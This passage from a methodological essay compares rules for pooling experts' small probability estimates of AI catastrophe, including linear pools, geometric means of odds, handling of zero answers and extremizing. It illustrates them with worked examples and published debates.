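If an estimator puts the damage from an attack at $1 million at the lowest, $21 million at the highest and $2 million as a best guess, the mean is $5 million. If the highest value drops to $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million, so an estimator who is merely more confident would appear to have found a 60% reduction in damage. The median would be less sensitive to this mistake, but it would also be less sensitive to a well-founded warning about very expensive attacks.

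*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its approach probably underestimates the total risk when extreme outcomes contribute much of the harm. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about a factor's average value, not how much individual attacks vary. An expert might be confident that the average attack costs between $1 million and $3 million, while knowing that a few attacks cost hundreds of millions. The paper recommends modelling such tail risks separately.

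The models also do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although more criminals may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose an expert thinks two situations are equally likely, one with 10 attackers and a 10% success rate, the other with 100 attackers and a 50% success rate. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is (1 + 50) / 2, or 25.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 55 × 0.3, or 16.5. Leaving out the link can therefore underestimate the risk even with a single expert, when no median is taken.

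## Which rule should combine small probabilities?

The linear pool, the ordinary average of the experts' probabilities, is the most common way to combine forecasts, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). For the panel of ten experts whose median was 1.5%, it gives 9.4%. Many forecasters prefer to average the experts' log-odds, which gives 1.4%. Both rules have sound mathematical justifications, but these rest on different assumptions about why the experts disagree.

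### The formulas

Suppose n experts give the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The table applies four rules to the panel of ten.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 9.4% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the k lowest and k highest answers, then average the other n − 2k | 5.5% (k = 1) |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p), converted back to a probability | 1.4% |
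| Geometric mean of probabilities | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 1.3% |

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging log-odds. The panel's log-odds run from −9.21, for the expert who said 0.01%, to 0, for the expert who said 50%. Their average is −4.235, which gives odds of e^(−4.235) ≈ 0.0145 and a probability of 0.0145 / 1.0145 ≈ 1.4%.

The geometric mean of probabilities is inconsistent. It gives a 1.3% chance that the catastrophe happens and an 88.9% chance that it doesn't, which add up to only 90.2%. Scaling both figures up so that they add to 100% raises the 1.3% to 1.4%, the same probability that the geometric mean of odds gives.

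The linear pool mostly reflects the high answers, while the geometric mean of odds responds to both high and low ones. If the least worried expert moved from 0.01% to one in a million, the linear pool would stay at 9.4% but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.9%. If the most worried expert moved from 50% to 99%, the linear pool would rise to 14.3% but the geometric mean of odds would rise only to 2.2%.

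### What a single zero does

If the least worried expert had said exactly 0%, the geometric mean of odds would be zero whatever the other nine said, because a product that includes a zero is zero. An answer of 100% would likewise make the result 100%. If one expert said 0% and another 100%, there would be no result. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that the formula needs at least one outcome that both people think possible.

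In the comments on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), Ted Sanders called it "wrong on its face" that one zero could decide the combined estimate. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that analysts can ignore anyone who answers zero, since that person isn't taking the question seriously. Sevilla also suggested winsorizing, which means replacing answers beyond chosen limits, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, with those limits.

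The choice matters a great deal. Here is the panel of ten again, with 0% in place of 0.01%:

| Treatment of the zero | Geometric mean of odds | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0% | 9.4% |
| Replace it with one in a million | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Move the lowest and highest answers to the next ones in | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| Replace it with 1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Leave the expert out | 2.5% | 10.5% |

Leaving out the zeros also removes the most sceptical people. Seven participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI at zero, and some of them may have thought hard about the question and rounded down. Organisers can avoid much of the problem by asking "1 in how many?", which makes one in ten million easier to write than zero.

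### If one expert is right

Suppose that exactly one of the ten experts has the right model of the risk, that each is equally likely to be that expert, and that the other nine answers add nothing. The law of total probability then says to multiply each expert's answer by the chance that this expert is right, and to add up the results:

0.1 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.1% + … + 0.1 × 50% = 9.4%.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. With ten equally weighted experts, the average can't be lower than a tenth of the highest answer. This limit is correct if each expert has a one in ten chance of being right. If one of them says 50%, the risk is then at least 5%, however low the other answers are.

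*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds another, about consistency. Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three pooled probabilities add up to less than 100%. An analyst can scale them up to a third each, but then the pooled probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.

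This could hide a risk on which everyone agrees. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but disagree about the likely cause:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Geometric pool, scaled to 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

The geometric pool combines two estimates of 10% into a total of about 6%. If the organisers had asked only whether a catastrophe would happen, the same formula would have given 10%. The linear pool gives 10% either way because it has the marginalisation property, which means that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards.

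The assumption that one expert is right and the rest add nothing is rarely true of a real panel, whose members read the same papers and hear each other's arguments. It is more accurate when experts reason from incompatible premises. Sevilla accepts the linear pool in such cases, for example to combine a forecast that assumes advanced AI will come from today's methods with one that assumes it will come from simulating human brains.

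### If the experts misjudge the same evidence

Now suppose that all the experts see the same evidence but each misjudges its strength. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an event by the strength of the evidence, so it is natural to measure these errors as multiples of the odds. If the right answer is 1%, an expert whose odds are ten times too high will say 9.2%, and one whose odds are ten times too low will say 0.1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives exactly 1%. The linear pool gives 4.6%, because a tenfold error upwards adds far more percentage points than a tenfold error downwards removes.

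Averaging log-odds is also externally Bayesian. This means that if everyone learns a new fact and agrees on how strongly it favours each outcome, the group gets the same result whether it pools its opinions before or after taking the fact into account. For example, suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and 10%, and then see a warning sign that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Averaging their log-odds with equal weight gives about 25% in either order.

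| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Linear pool | 36.8% | 30.9% |

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the theory behind such rules. Under some technical conditions, only linear pools have the marginalisation property, while geometric pools are the well-known example of externally Bayesian rules. An analyst therefore has to decide which property matters more. *Opinion Pooling*, a later survey, evaluates the rules by their practical and epistemic goals as well as their formal properties.

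The linear pool looks incoherent in the table because the table keeps the experts' weights equal after the warning sign appears. The expert who said 10% thought a catastrophe more likely, and so would have been less surprised by the sign. If one expert's model is correct but we don't know which, the sign is evidence for that expert's model, and the expert's weight should rise from 50% to about 64%. Updating and then pooling with the new weights gives 36.8%, the same as pooling and then updating. External Bayesianity with fixed weights is therefore attractive only if new evidence shouldn't change how much the group trusts each expert.

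In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, geometric pooling uses only half of the available evidence. Two people start with the same beliefs about a possibly biased coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they geometrically pool their full beliefs about the bias, the result is the same as if one person had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they saw 100 heads in 200, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half of the tosses. A linear pool of their beliefs has two peaks, one on either side of 50%, although the combined evidence suggests a fair coin.

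This supports pooling whole sets of beliefs geometrically, but not taking the geometric mean of odds when each person reports only one probability. Pettigrew and Weisberg also prove that if the two samples are the same size and the shared starting beliefs follow a Beta distribution, the geometrically pooled beliefs imply a chance of heads on the next toss that equals the linear average of the two people's predictions.

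Suppose two teams each test an AI system 1,000 times, find 2 and 8 dangerous failures, and report risks of 0.2% and 0.8%. Together they found 10 failures in 2,000 tests, or 0.5%, which equals the linear pool of their estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%. If one team had found no failures and reported 0%, the geometric mean would be zero, even though the other team had seen the system fail.

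### Sevilla's case and Ord's objections

Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default rule, partly because the linear pool ignores very low answers. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider with better information puts it at 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%. If the insider instead says 0.01%, the linear pool falls only to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

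That example assumes the answer by supposing that the person with the low estimate knows more. *Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability need not come from strong evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin will give any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. Someone who gives one sequence a probability of 10% has a more surprising belief, and presumably some reason for it.

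A commenter on the essay offered a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Another commenter replied with the same numbers in a different setting, where ten people estimate how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine say one in 100 million, based on the length of the sequence. The tenth says one in ten after finding that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it. An analyst who sees only the ten numbers cannot tell which case applies.

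The philosopher Toby Ord objected that a rule can score well on forecasts and still lead to bad decisions. In one of Ord's examples, a person chooses between something worth 10 for certain and a chance p of something worth 500. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool of 5.05% makes the gamble worth about 25, so the person should take it. The geometric mean of odds, about 1%, makes it worth about 5, which is less than the certain 10.

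Ord then lowered the second expert's answer to one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds would then make the gamble a bad choice even if the prize were 1,000 times as large. Ord thought this absurd because one of the two experts still sees a 10% chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to preventing a catastrophe, where the prize is the harm avoided.

Ord also imagined two surveyors assessing whether a building will collapse tonight, one of whom puts the chance at 50% and the other at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, but Ord would not advise anyone to sleep there. Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, replied that well-calibrated experts would almost never disagree that much, and that a surveyor willing to bet heavily at the lower figure would deserve a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientific experts often run a model and report its output,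 such as one in a trillion, as the probability, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. This is a serious problem for rare catastrophes, because the chance of a mistake in the model can easily exceed the risk it calculates.

Ord did not claim that the linear pool is always the best rule. If two experts put an institution's annual chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, they expect it to last 10 and 1,000 years. Someone who cares about how long it lasts should average those lifetimes, which gives 505 years. The linear pool of the annual risks implies about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds about 100.

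In another of Ord's examples, no average of the forecasts gives the right answer. A dealer gives three players one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards and each say the third has a 50% chance of winning. So neither of them has the king, and the third player is certain to win. Sevilla later argued that such cases are unusual, because each additional forecast normally adds less information than the one before, whereas here the second forecast makes the outcome certain.

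By the end of the exchange, Sevilla and Ord agreed more than they had at the start. Sevilla accepted that different situations need different rules, but still favoured the geometric mean of odds when the experts have already weighed all the arguments. Ord concluded that the right pooled figure depends on more than the estimates themselves.

### What ordinary forecasting questions can show

Sevilla's empirical case rests mainly on two large comparisons. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median. Another forecaster, Simon M, then compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. Lower scores are better on both measures:

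| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score penalises forecasters more heavily the lower the probability they gave to what happened. The geometric mean of odds scored best on both, but the weights mattered more than the rule. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, its Brier score worsened from 0.116 to 0.130.

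In an older experiment, groups of four answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well. Most individual answers were between 5% and 95%, where the two rules rarely differ much.

These results provide little evidence about catastrophes. Simon M's calculation used whole-percentage forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it included no answers of 0.1% or one in a million, which make the rules' results differ most in the panel of ten. It also included no zeros.

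The Brier score would also barely register differences between small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten but scores only 0.00008 worse on average than one who says 1%. The gap between the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus was 0.006, about 75 times as large. The log score distinguishes small probabilities better, with an average penalty of about 0.014 for the same mistake. It still needs many questions, because even with 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen.

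The choice of score also favours a particular rule. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Eric Neyman, who studies how to combine forecasts, has shown that the linear pool (30%) offers the largest guaranteed improvement over picking one expert at random under the Brier score, while the geometric mean of odds (25%) does so under the log score. Neyman suggests that people who care about the difference between 1% and 0.01% have reason to prefer the log score and the geometric mean of odds, while those who would round both to zero might as well use the linear pool.

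That advice suits someone who wants accurate forecasts of small probabilities. But Ord's objection still applies for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

Another, simpler explanation for the Metaculus results is that forecasters there were underconfident before 2020. The geometric mean of odds tends to be lower than the linear pool when most answers are below 50% and higher when most are above it, so it does well when a group is underconfident. On 330 more recent questions its advantage shrank, with a Brier score of 0.090 against 0.094. Nobody knows whether experts on AI catastrophe are underconfident or overconfident, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

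### The dispute over "dissolving" AI risk

In 2022, Alex Bates, writing as Froolow, used the geometric mean of odds to argue that most estimates of AI risk are too high. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* starts from Carlsmith's method of dividing a catastrophe into steps that must all happen. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents assumed that someone had invented AGI and estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it.

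| Step | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

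Multiplying the six figures gives 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, the pooled answer was 23.2%.

Bates argued that these figures leave out uncertainty about each step. To include it, Bates used a computer to pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why humans have seen no alien civilisations. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, about 5% were 50% or higher, and the geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

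Many results were low because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% cannot raise that. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The headline figure of 1.6% depends heavily on the pooling rule. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, and Zach Stein-Perlman argued in the comments on Schukraft's announcement that Bates should have reported this instead. Another critic pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. If 7.6% is really the chance of living in such a world, these worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the total risk, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

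A bet shows why decisions should use the mean probability. Suppose the probability of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the overall chance of winning is 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds puts the chance of winning at about 9%, so someone relying on it would refuse the bet. The reply is decisive if the 5,000 results represent possible worlds with known chances, but Sevilla's case for averaging log-odds concerns several people's opinions about the same world.

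The order of pooling and multiplying also matters. Bates also used the geometric mean of odds for the six steps, so the 18.7% and the 1.6% come from the same answers and the same rule. Pooling each step before multiplying raises the result because most answers were above 50%, where the geometric mean of odds tends to be higher than the ordinary mean. Pooling after multiplying lowers it because most products are small. With ordinary means, the order hardly matters. Multiplying the mean answers for the six steps gives 9.7%, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 results.

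Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds but thought Bates had applied it to the wrong numbers. The simulation picks each step's answer from a different person, which treats the answers as independent, although someone who is optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the next. Sevilla would have multiplied each person's six answers together before pooling. Bates tried this at another reader's request and got about 2.3%. This change affected the estimate much less than switching to the ordinary mean did.

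The 2.3% is still only a tenth of the 23.2% that the same people gave when asked directly. Some respondents may not have properly assumed that the earlier steps had happened, and people often avoid answers close to 100%. Either habit makes the product of many steps too low. Someone with no idea might answer 50% for each of six steps, which multiply to 1.6%. Several critics also argued that a catastrophe could skip some of these steps, a possibility the model leaves out.

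A few low answers had a large effect too. Bates had replaced every answer of 0% with 1% and every answer of 100% with 99%, so zeros did not reduce the result to zero. But when a reader asked about excluding the most extreme answers, removing the lowest tenth for each step helped raise the geometric mean of odds to roughly 7%.

Bates saw a good argument for the ordinary mean, but thought the distribution matters more than any single figure. Suppose a homeowner hears that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10% annual risk of fire. A builder then explains that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% risk and the rest have 1%. The homeowner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to buy expensive insurance. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low.

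The comparison works only if the simulated worlds reflect real facts that someone could discover. The survey asked each person for a single probability for each step. One respondent who says 50% might think the outcome is a coin toss, while another might think the step is either nearly certain or nearly impossible but not know which. The simulation treats them alike, although only the second believes there is something to find out. The spread in its results measures how much the respondents disagreed, which is a poor substitute for how uncertain each of them was.

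### Choosing a rule by why experts differ

In the panel where nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the choice of rule depends on why the experts disagree.

| Why the tenth expert said 50% | Suitable rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The expert misread the question | Median or trimmed mean | 0.1% |
| All ten misjudged the same evidence, with errors that cancel out in log-odds | Geometric mean of odds | 0.2% |
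| One of the ten has the right model, and each is equally likely to be that expert | Linear pool | 5.1% |
| The expert has seen decisive test results that the others have not | Follow the tenth expert | 50% |

Usually nobody knows the reason for certain. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* describes a "supra-Bayesian" approach, in which the decision-maker treats the experts' opinions as data and uses Bayes' rule to combine them with a prior view. The decision-maker must judge how likely each expert would be to give a particular answer if the catastrophe were coming and if it weren't, but few organisers can make that judgment.

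A rougher version needs only a judgment about how likely the tenth expert is to be right. If a decision-maker puts that chance at 20%, and the chance that the others are right at 80%, the risk is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%. If the tenth expert's chance is only 1%, the risk is about 0.6%. The linear pool's 5.1% corresponds to a chance of 10%, simply because the panel has ten members. With one dissenter among 100 members, that chance would drop to 1%, even if the dissenter's reasons were just as good.

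## Does extremizing rescue rare outcomes or bury them further?

An average lies between the lowest and highest estimates. If experts hold different pieces of evidence, the right answer may lie outside that range, so extremizing moves the pooled probability further from a reference point. That point is usually 50%, which means that every probability below 50% moves towards zero and a rare catastrophe looks even less likely. If the reference point is lower than the pooled probability, extremizing raises the probability instead. For the panel of ten experts, a pooled estimate of 1.4% can become 0.0025% with a reference point of 50%, or 44% with a lower one.

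### Why an average can be too timid

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one toss come up heads and raises their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right answer is 4/5. Any average of the two forecasts is 2/3, and the forecasts alone don't show whether the forecasters saw the same toss.

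Each toss of heads doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1 after the first and 4:1 after the second. If two forecasters each saw one toss of heads, their average forecast is 2:1, which includes only one doubling. The correct log-odds are twice the average log-odds if the forecasters saw different tosses, and equal to the average if they saw the same one.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why average forecasts are too close to 50%. One is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%, because answers there have more room to err towards the middle than away from it. This effect does not apply to the median or, arguably, to the mean of the log-odds.

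The other reason, which affects all three, is that forecasters know they are missing some of the evidence, so they hedge by staying closer to 50%. Each may be right to do so, but the group as a whole is missing less than any one member. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found the same weakness in four years of geopolitical forecasts, where simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise and hardly at all by combining what different people knew.

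### The standard formula and its evidence

The standard method multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor d greater than 1. If p is the pooled probability, the result is

p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d).

Extremizing with d = 2.5 turns 70% into 89% and 30% into 11%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art way to combine forecasts, but notes that an ordinary average is sensible if the experts' evidence overlaps heavily.

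Baron and colleagues fitted the factor to forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year of their study, 1,973 people answered an average of 47 questions each. For each of 80 questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers split the forecasters by self-rated expertise, then looked for the d that gave the best average Brier score.

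| Self-rated expertise | Pooled by | Best d | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Lower scores are better, so extremizing helped in every case. The amount of correction needed also fits the explanation. Medians needed less than means because random error distorts them less, and people who considered themselves more expert needed less, presumably because they thought they were missing less. But the researchers chose each factor using the same questions on which they measured the improvement, which makes the method look better than it is. They also mention later cases where the best factor was below 1, probably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

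*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on the 69 geopolitical questions described earlier. The formula beat several widely used rules.

Tournament scoring can also make exaggerated forecasts look more accurate. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. Under a rule that averages scores over the time a question is open, a forecaster who starts with 75% gets a better expected Brier score (0.15) than one who gives the true 60% (0.168), so extremizing would seem to improve a forecast that was already correct. For a rare event, however, this rule would discourage extremizing. If the true chance were 1%, a forecast of about 2% would get the best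 expected score.

### What happens to a small probability

The table applies the standard formula to the panel of ten.

| Pooling rule | No extremizing | d = 1.5 | d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 9.4% | 3.2% | 0.35% |
| Median | 1.5% | 0.19% | 0.0029% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.17% | 0.0025% |

With a million lives at stake, extremizing the geometric mean of odds with d = 2.5 cuts the expected loss from about 14,000 deaths to 25. That implies a probability of 0.0025%, a quarter of the panel's lowest estimate, 0.01%.

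An extremizing factor of 2.5 is probably too large for averaged log-odds. The factors near 2.5 and 3 in the study by Baron and colleagues apply to mean probabilities, and they partly correct for random error that averaging log-odds may already have dealt with. But even a factor of 1.5 cuts the panel's risk estimate to about an eighth of its original value.

Moving an estimate away from 50% can be a mistake. Suppose a larger basket holds 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin. If a coin drawn from it lands heads once, the chance that it is the two-headed coin rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Two forecasters who each saw a different toss of that coin land heads would both say 0.2%, and the correct combined estimate is 0.4%. The standard formula with d = 2 gives 0.0004%, about a thousand times too low. Both forecasters had evidence for the rare outcome, but the formula lowers their estimate because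 it is below 50%.

### Moving away from a baseline

In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue that extremizing should move a forecast away from the baseline, meaning the probability everyone believed before seeing their own evidence. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. They point out that several earlier methods assume a baseline of 50% or leave the baseline out.

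If L is the average log-odds of the forecasts and b is the log-odds of the baseline, the corrected formula is

extremized log-odds = b + d × (L − b).

With a baseline of 50%, b is zero and this is the standard formula. With a baseline of 0.1% and d = 2, it gives the right answer of 0.4% for the basket of 1,000 coins. For the panel of ten, starting from the geometric mean of odds of 1.4%, the results are:

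| Baseline | d = 1.5 | d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17% | 0.0025% |
| 5% | 0.75% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 5.2% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 15% | 96% |

A lower baseline gives a higher result, because experts who started at 0.01% and now average 1.4% must have seen strong evidence of danger. If they had started at 5%, the same average would mean their evidence was reassuring. The calculation makes sense only if the experts started from the chosen baseline.

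In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) calculated the extremizing factor with the best worst-case performance when nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. They assumed, roughly, that each additional expert's evidence adds less than the previous expert's. The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches 1.73 as the panel grows. It is a compromise, because in one of their examples the best factor is 1 if all the experts have the same evidence and equals the number of experts if their evidence is independent.

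Performance here means the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a rule captures, where the maximum is what someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve. With five experts, an ordinary average is guaranteed to capture at least 34%, and extremizing raises that guarantee to 41%. Without knowing the baseline, no rule can do substantially better than averaging. This case for extremizing therefore depends on the baseline, which is the hardest number to find for an AI catastrophe.

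Their rule also applies to ordinary averages of quantities such as economic growth. Applied directly to the panel's linear pool, it gives about 15% with a baseline of 0.1%, but about −16% with a baseline of 50%, which isn't a probability. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, avoided this problem by applying their factor to log-odds, and tested the result on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All the methods below give recent forecasts more weight:

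| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, with the best-fitting d (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 50%, with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 36%, with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Sevilla had worried that studies that chose d in hindsight might have overfit it. The theoretical factor did almost exactly as well as the fitted one, which is evidence that the benefit of extremizing was real on these questions. But Metaculus forecasters were underconfident before 2020, and a group that has since become better calibrated needs less correction.

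Moving the baseline from 50% to 36% doubled the improvement in the Brier score from extremizing, but increased the improvement in the log score by only a little over half. 36% was the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Sevilla acknowledges that this share was known only in hindsight, though it seemed fairly stable over time. Neyman, who read a draft, doubted that "baseline" had a clear meaning for such forecasts and thought the extremizing factor should come from data.

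### Finding a baseline for a catastrophe

A Metaculus baseline can come from hundreds of past questions, but there is no comparable record for human extinction caused by AI. In the comments on Sevilla's article, Alex Mennen suggested two other sources, an earlier forecast on the same question and a group of well-calibrated people with little specialist knowledge who would answer without much research. The group's estimate would stand in for what the experts believed before they studied the subject.

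Estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show how much the result depends on the baseline. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the 29 AI experts' median was 3%. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for 29 experts, about 1.69, raises the experts' 3% to about 12% if the baseline is the superforecasters' median, but lowers it to about 0.3% if the baseline is 50%.

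Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk. The superforecasters had debated the question with experts in teams, so their median isn't an uninformed starting point. People who were already worried may also be more likely to become AI risk experts, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect who chose the field rather than what they learned there.

### When the correction can be tested

Extremizing corrects a real bias, and it makes sense for a forecasting platform with many similar questions and known outcomes. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that the analyst needs at least two numbers, the reference point and the amount of extremizing. A weather service can estimate both from past rain forecasts and check them on new ones.

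Hanea and colleagues note that measuring experts' performance reliably requires far more questions with known answers when experts estimate probabilities than when they estimate quantities. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers some support for extremizing without such data. In its model, moving a pooled forecast slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. That is a reason to extremize slightly across many ordinary questions, but it gives no assurance about a single rare event, where one large error could outweigh many small gains.

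Researchers could ask AI experts about events that will soon resolve, such as scores on AI tests, and fit a factor to those answers. But a factor that works for questions in the middle of the scale could be badly wrong for rare events without anyone noticing, because errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. With d = 2.5, extremizing away from 50% turns a correct 1% into 0.001%, a thousand times too low, but worsens the expected score by only 0.0001.

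### How much evidence do AI experts share?

Even with a correct baseline, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. In an example adapted from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Both start knowing nothing about the default rate, so their baseline is 50%, and each then sees the records of two past loans. One sees two defaults and estimates 75%, while the other sees one default and one repayment and estimates 50%. The average is 62.5%.

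If the experts saw four different loans, then three of the four defaulted and the right combined answer is 66.7%. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, so together they saw two defaults among three loans and the right answer is 60%, which is closer to the baseline than the average is. The average of the same two forecasts should therefore be extremized in the first case but moved toward the baseline in the second.

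In a more general model by Lichtendahl and colleagues, k equally informed experts together receive a weight of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their information. This weight plays much the same role as d, although the model uses a different scale from log-odds. For ten experts it is 10 if their information is unrelated, 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9.

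The correlation is probably high for AI experts because they read many of the same papers, see the same published test results and know the same arguments about loss of control. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that shared information is common because experts often have similar training or use similar models. A Delphi study increases the overlap by showing everyone the panel's reasons, so an analyst should extremize its final answers less than its first ones. A panel of personas played by a single language model may provide almost no separate evidence to combine.

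Some AI experts have private evidence. Employees of different companies may each have seen unpublished tests in which a model behaved dangerously. If so, the risk based on all their evidence together could be higher than any of them thinks. Extremizing away from 50% would instead lower the combined estimate if their individual estimates were below 50%. Asking what each person has seen would be more useful than choosing an extremizing factor.

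Neyman suspects that analysts should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because agreement suggests shared evidence. But wide disagreement about AI risk may not justify a large extremizing factor, since extremizing assumes that experts started from the same baseline and disagree because they have different evidence. In the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI, sharing evidence barely narrowed the gap, which seemed to come mainly from different assumptions about how the world works.

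At the end of that project, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Averaging the log-odds of the two medians gives 1.7%. With d = 1.5, taking the sceptics' figure as the baseline raises this to 6.2%, while taking the worried group's figure lowers it to 0.45%. An analyst who used the sceptics' baseline would therefore publish a risk almost 14 times as high as that published by an analyst who used the worried group's.

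## What happens to early dates when AI timelines are pooled?

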